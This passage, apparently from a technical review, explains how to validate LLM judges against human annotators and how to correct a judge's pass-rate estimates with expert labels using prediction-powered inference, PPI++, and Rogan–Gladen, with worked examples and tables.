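For each person, the test calculates the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. The judge wins if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the people, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

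The margin is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, because replacing an expert saves more money. A judge could therefore pass with a share of 0.70 against an expert's 0.85. This makes sense for deciding whether a judge is worth its price, but it allows the largest shortfall on the tasks that need the most knowledge. A smaller margin makes more sense when the main concern is harm from a wrong verdict.

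Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. Results also varied within a dataset. For example, on images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether the lesion was asymmetrical.

The test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, the disagreement (1 minus alpha) grows by no more than a tenth. For example, if three people have an alpha of 0.60, the panel with the judge needs at least 0.56.

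They ran this test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). When each judge used the best of up to five prompts, the number rose to 95 (47%), although trying several prompts on the same data gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Results depended heavily on the task. All the judges passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

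One dataset, of small photographs of objects and animals, had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test against them. Nine combinations of judge and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

They also examined the problem raised by *Beyond correlation*, that noisy human labels can make a poor judge look good. In simulations, a judge that answered at random passed only when the human annotators' alpha was below 0.1. They therefore advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

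A judge that passes either test is an acceptable substitute for a typical member of the group that supplied the labels. Neither test can detect a mistake that the judge and the whole group share. The datasets also consist mostly of opinions, preferences and simple classifications rather than verdicts on records, queries or proofs, so the pass rates are weak evidence of how well a judge evaluates structured outputs.

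### Building a metric from a few ratings

When no existing judge passes, a small set of human ratings can help to build a better one. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs about 80 ratings. A language model first proposes criteria for the task and turns them into 17 LLM-based metrics. The system then searches a bank of 48 existing metrics for relevant ones and keeps the most promising of the generated and existing metrics. It fits a regression that weights each metric by how well it predicts the human ratings. It then reports the chosen metrics and their weights, so users can see what determines the combined score.

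Ryan and colleagues tested AutoMetrics on five tasks with ordinary human ratings. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and reflects how often two sets of scores put a pair of outputs in the same order. With the Qwen3-32B model, AutoMetrics scored between 0.145 and 0.382, at least as high as every alternative they tried. A tau of 0.3 means that the metric and the people order roughly two thirds of the pairs the same way, which may be good enough for comparing versions of a product but not for accepting a single output.

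The lowest score, 0.145, was for code edits, the only one of the five tasks with a structured output. The human signal was whether a programmer accepted the suggested edit, which is a noisy sign of whether the code was correct. The system also did badly on travel plans when it used GPT-4o-mini, with a tau of −0.03, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary LLM judge using the same model. That dataset had only 72 items, so the system had little to learn from and the uncertainty was wide.

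### Correcting a judge's average score

An LLM judge that is too unreliable to replace an expert can still help estimate a system's overall pass rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that, used alone, a judge's many scores give a biased estimate and a few expert labels give an imprecise one.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines expert labels with automatic scores. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for scientific data in general. An evaluator takes the automatic judge's average score over all the outputs and adds the average difference between the experts' scores and the judge's on the outputs that both have scored.

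Suppose an LLM judge passes 70% of 2,000 outputs, and experts label a random 200 of them. The judge passes 140 of the 200, including 20 that the experts fail, and it fails four that the experts pass. The judge's pass rate on the sample is therefore too high by (20 − 4)/200, or 8 percentage points:

corrected pass rate = 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62

The standard error has one part for the correction and another for the judge's average. The difference between judge and expert is 1 on 20 outputs, −1 on four and 0 on the other 176, so its variance is 24/200 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Together they give:

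standard error = √(0.1136/200 + 0.21/2,000) ≈ 0.026

The 200 expert labels alone would also give 62%, but with a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/200) ≈ 0.034. Reaching 0.026 with expert labels alone would take about 350 of them, so the judge's scores are worth about 150 extra labels. At GDPval's price those would cost $12,900. (The formula treats the 200 and the 2,000 as separate samples. Because they overlap here, the true error is slightly smaller, at about 0.025.)

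PPI improves precision by using the judge's scores to correct for a labelled sample that is unusually easy or hard. Suppose the random 200 happened to contain more good outputs than usual, so that the judge passed 73% of them and the experts passed 65%. The expert labels alone would give an estimate of 65%. PPI still gives 62%, because the judge's lower pass rate on the full set suggests that the sample was easier than average.

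Adding more judge scores soon stops helping. Even with an unlimited number, the standard error in the example would only fall to 2.4 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the judge's 24 mistakes. Using a worse judge can give a larger standard error than ignoring the judge. If the judge had wrongly passed 40 outputs and wrongly failed 24, the correction would still be 8 points, but the standard error would be 4.1 points.

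*PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing how much weight to give the judge's scores. A weight of 0 uses only the expert labels, and a weight of 1 is ordinary PPI. In the example, the best weight is about 0.8, which lowers the standard error from 2.6 to 2.4 points. For the worse judge, the best weight is about 0.3 and the standard error is 3.3 points, slightly lower than with expert labels alone. The method is essentially never worse than ordinary PPI or expert labels alone.

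*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* suggests that 50 to 100 expert labels can be enough to correct a much larger set. In the example above, ordinary PPI would have a standard error of 4.9 points with 50 labels and 3.5 points with 100, giving 95% intervals of about 10 and 7 points on either side of the estimate. Intervals that wide would reveal a badly biased judge but could not separate two good systems. The review also recommends first deciding how much uncertainty is acceptable for the decision, which is better advice than any fixed number. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for calculating how many human labels a target precision requires.

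### When the correction fails

PPI can work with an inaccurate judge, but the judge must be independent of the labels used for the correction. If an evaluator rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the 200 expert labels, then uses the same 200 for the correction, they will underestimate the judge's errors. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) call this double-dipping in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. When they did it with data on house prices, the intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using one set of labels to write the prompt and another to correct the scores.

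Labels from one model may not work for another. The temptation to reuse them comes from an older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. It needs only the judge's sensitivity (the share of right outputs it passes) and its specificity (the share of wrong outputs it rejects):

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

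In the example, sensitivity is 120/124 ≈ 0.97 and specificity is 56/76 ≈ 0.74, and the formula again gives 62%. Both rates seem to depend on the judge and not on the model being judged, so an evaluator might measure them once and apply them to every model.

Fiedler tested this on multiple-subject exam questions with known answers, so each estimate could be compared with the true value. The table gives the difference in accuracy between two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. A positive number means Gemma did better.

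| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels shared between models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

The shared correction made the comparison worse in both subjects. In biology it put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen (95% interval 19 to 49), although Gemma was actually ahead. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Youden's J, the denominator of the formula, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by such small numbers greatly magnifies any mismatch between the models.

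PPI++ with separate labels got the direction right, but it estimated the difference at three times its true size, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) narrowly missed the true value. Fiedler concludes that no method deserves much confidence when J is this low. Evaluators should report J for each model and weaken their claims if it is small or differs between models. A shared correction can still mislead when the values of J are similar. In mathematics, they were close enough that the difference could be due to chance, but the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied.

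Faulty expert labels are harder to detect, because PPI corrects the judge's scores towards the expert labels even when those labels are wrong. If each expert label were right 82% of the time, whether the output was good or bad, a measured pass rate of 62% would correspond to a true rate of (0.62 − 0.18)/(0.82 − 0.18) ≈ 69%. This 7-point error is larger than the 5-point margin of the 95% interval, and collecting more labels of the same quality would narrow the interval without reducing the error. Using the majority label from three experts would cut the error to about 3 points, at three times the cost per output.

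### Choosing which outputs experts see

PPI also assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample. In the example, experts would read 200 outputs to find 24 mistakes, which can seem a waste of their time. They could instead read only the outputs on which two automatic checks disagree, much as the agent-assisted audits of database queries directed experts to suspicious questions, but those outputs would not be a random sample.

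*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends that experts first label a small set of outputs to measure how reliable the automatic judge is, and then spend most of their remaining time on risky, borderline or disputed cases. The best use of their time also depends on whether the judge more often accepts bad outputs or rejects good ones. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, people accepted 96.4% of the explanations that the judge had accepted, and 33 of the 42 disagreements were explanations that the judge had wrongly rejected. Reviewers checking that judge would therefore do best to focus on its rejections.

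Reviewing only the cases where the checks disagree misses the mistakes they share. For example, all three of Grayzel's cheap judges accepted 45 proofs that the experts had rejected.

It also distorts the estimated pass rate. Suppose the judge in the example wrongly passes 200 of the full 2,000 outputs and wrongly fails 40. A second check disagrees with it on 300 outputs, which include 120 of the wrong passes and 30 of the wrong failures. The other 90 mistakes are among the 1,700 outputs on which the two checks agree.

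| How the evaluator uses expert labels | Estimated pass rate |
|---|---|
| Ignores them and uses the judge alone | 70% |
| Labels the 300 disputed outputs and applies their error rate to all 2,000 | 40% |
| Labels the 300 disputed outputs and assumes the judge is right on the rest | 65.5% |
| Labels a random 100 disputed and a random 100 undisputed outputs, then weights them | about 62% |
| True pass rate | 62% |

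Experts saw a third of the disputed outputs but only one in 17 of the others, so the weighting counts each labelled disputed output three times and each labelled undisputed output 17 times. Song and colleagues describe versions of PPI that use this method, called inverse probability weighting. It works only if the evaluator knows each output's chance of selection and no output has a chance of zero. If experts see none of the undisputed outputs, weighting cannot account for the 90 mistakes among them.

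In this example, labelling 100 outputs from each group finds about 55 of the judge's mistakes instead of 24. The estimate of the pass rate improves much less, with a standard error of about 2.1 points for these 2,000 outputs compared with 2.4 for a simple random sample of 200. Disputed cases are therefore the best use of expert time when the goal is to repair individual outputs, such as faulty database records. They add little to an estimate of a system's accuracy, which still requires the random sample.

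Some evaluators choose what to label next based on the results so far, for example by asking people to compare whichever two models are closest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work combining judges with human feedback assumes that earlier answers don't influence this choice. Newer versions of PPI allow earlier answers to influence the choice, but ordinary PPI's confidence intervals are not reliable when labels are chosen this way.
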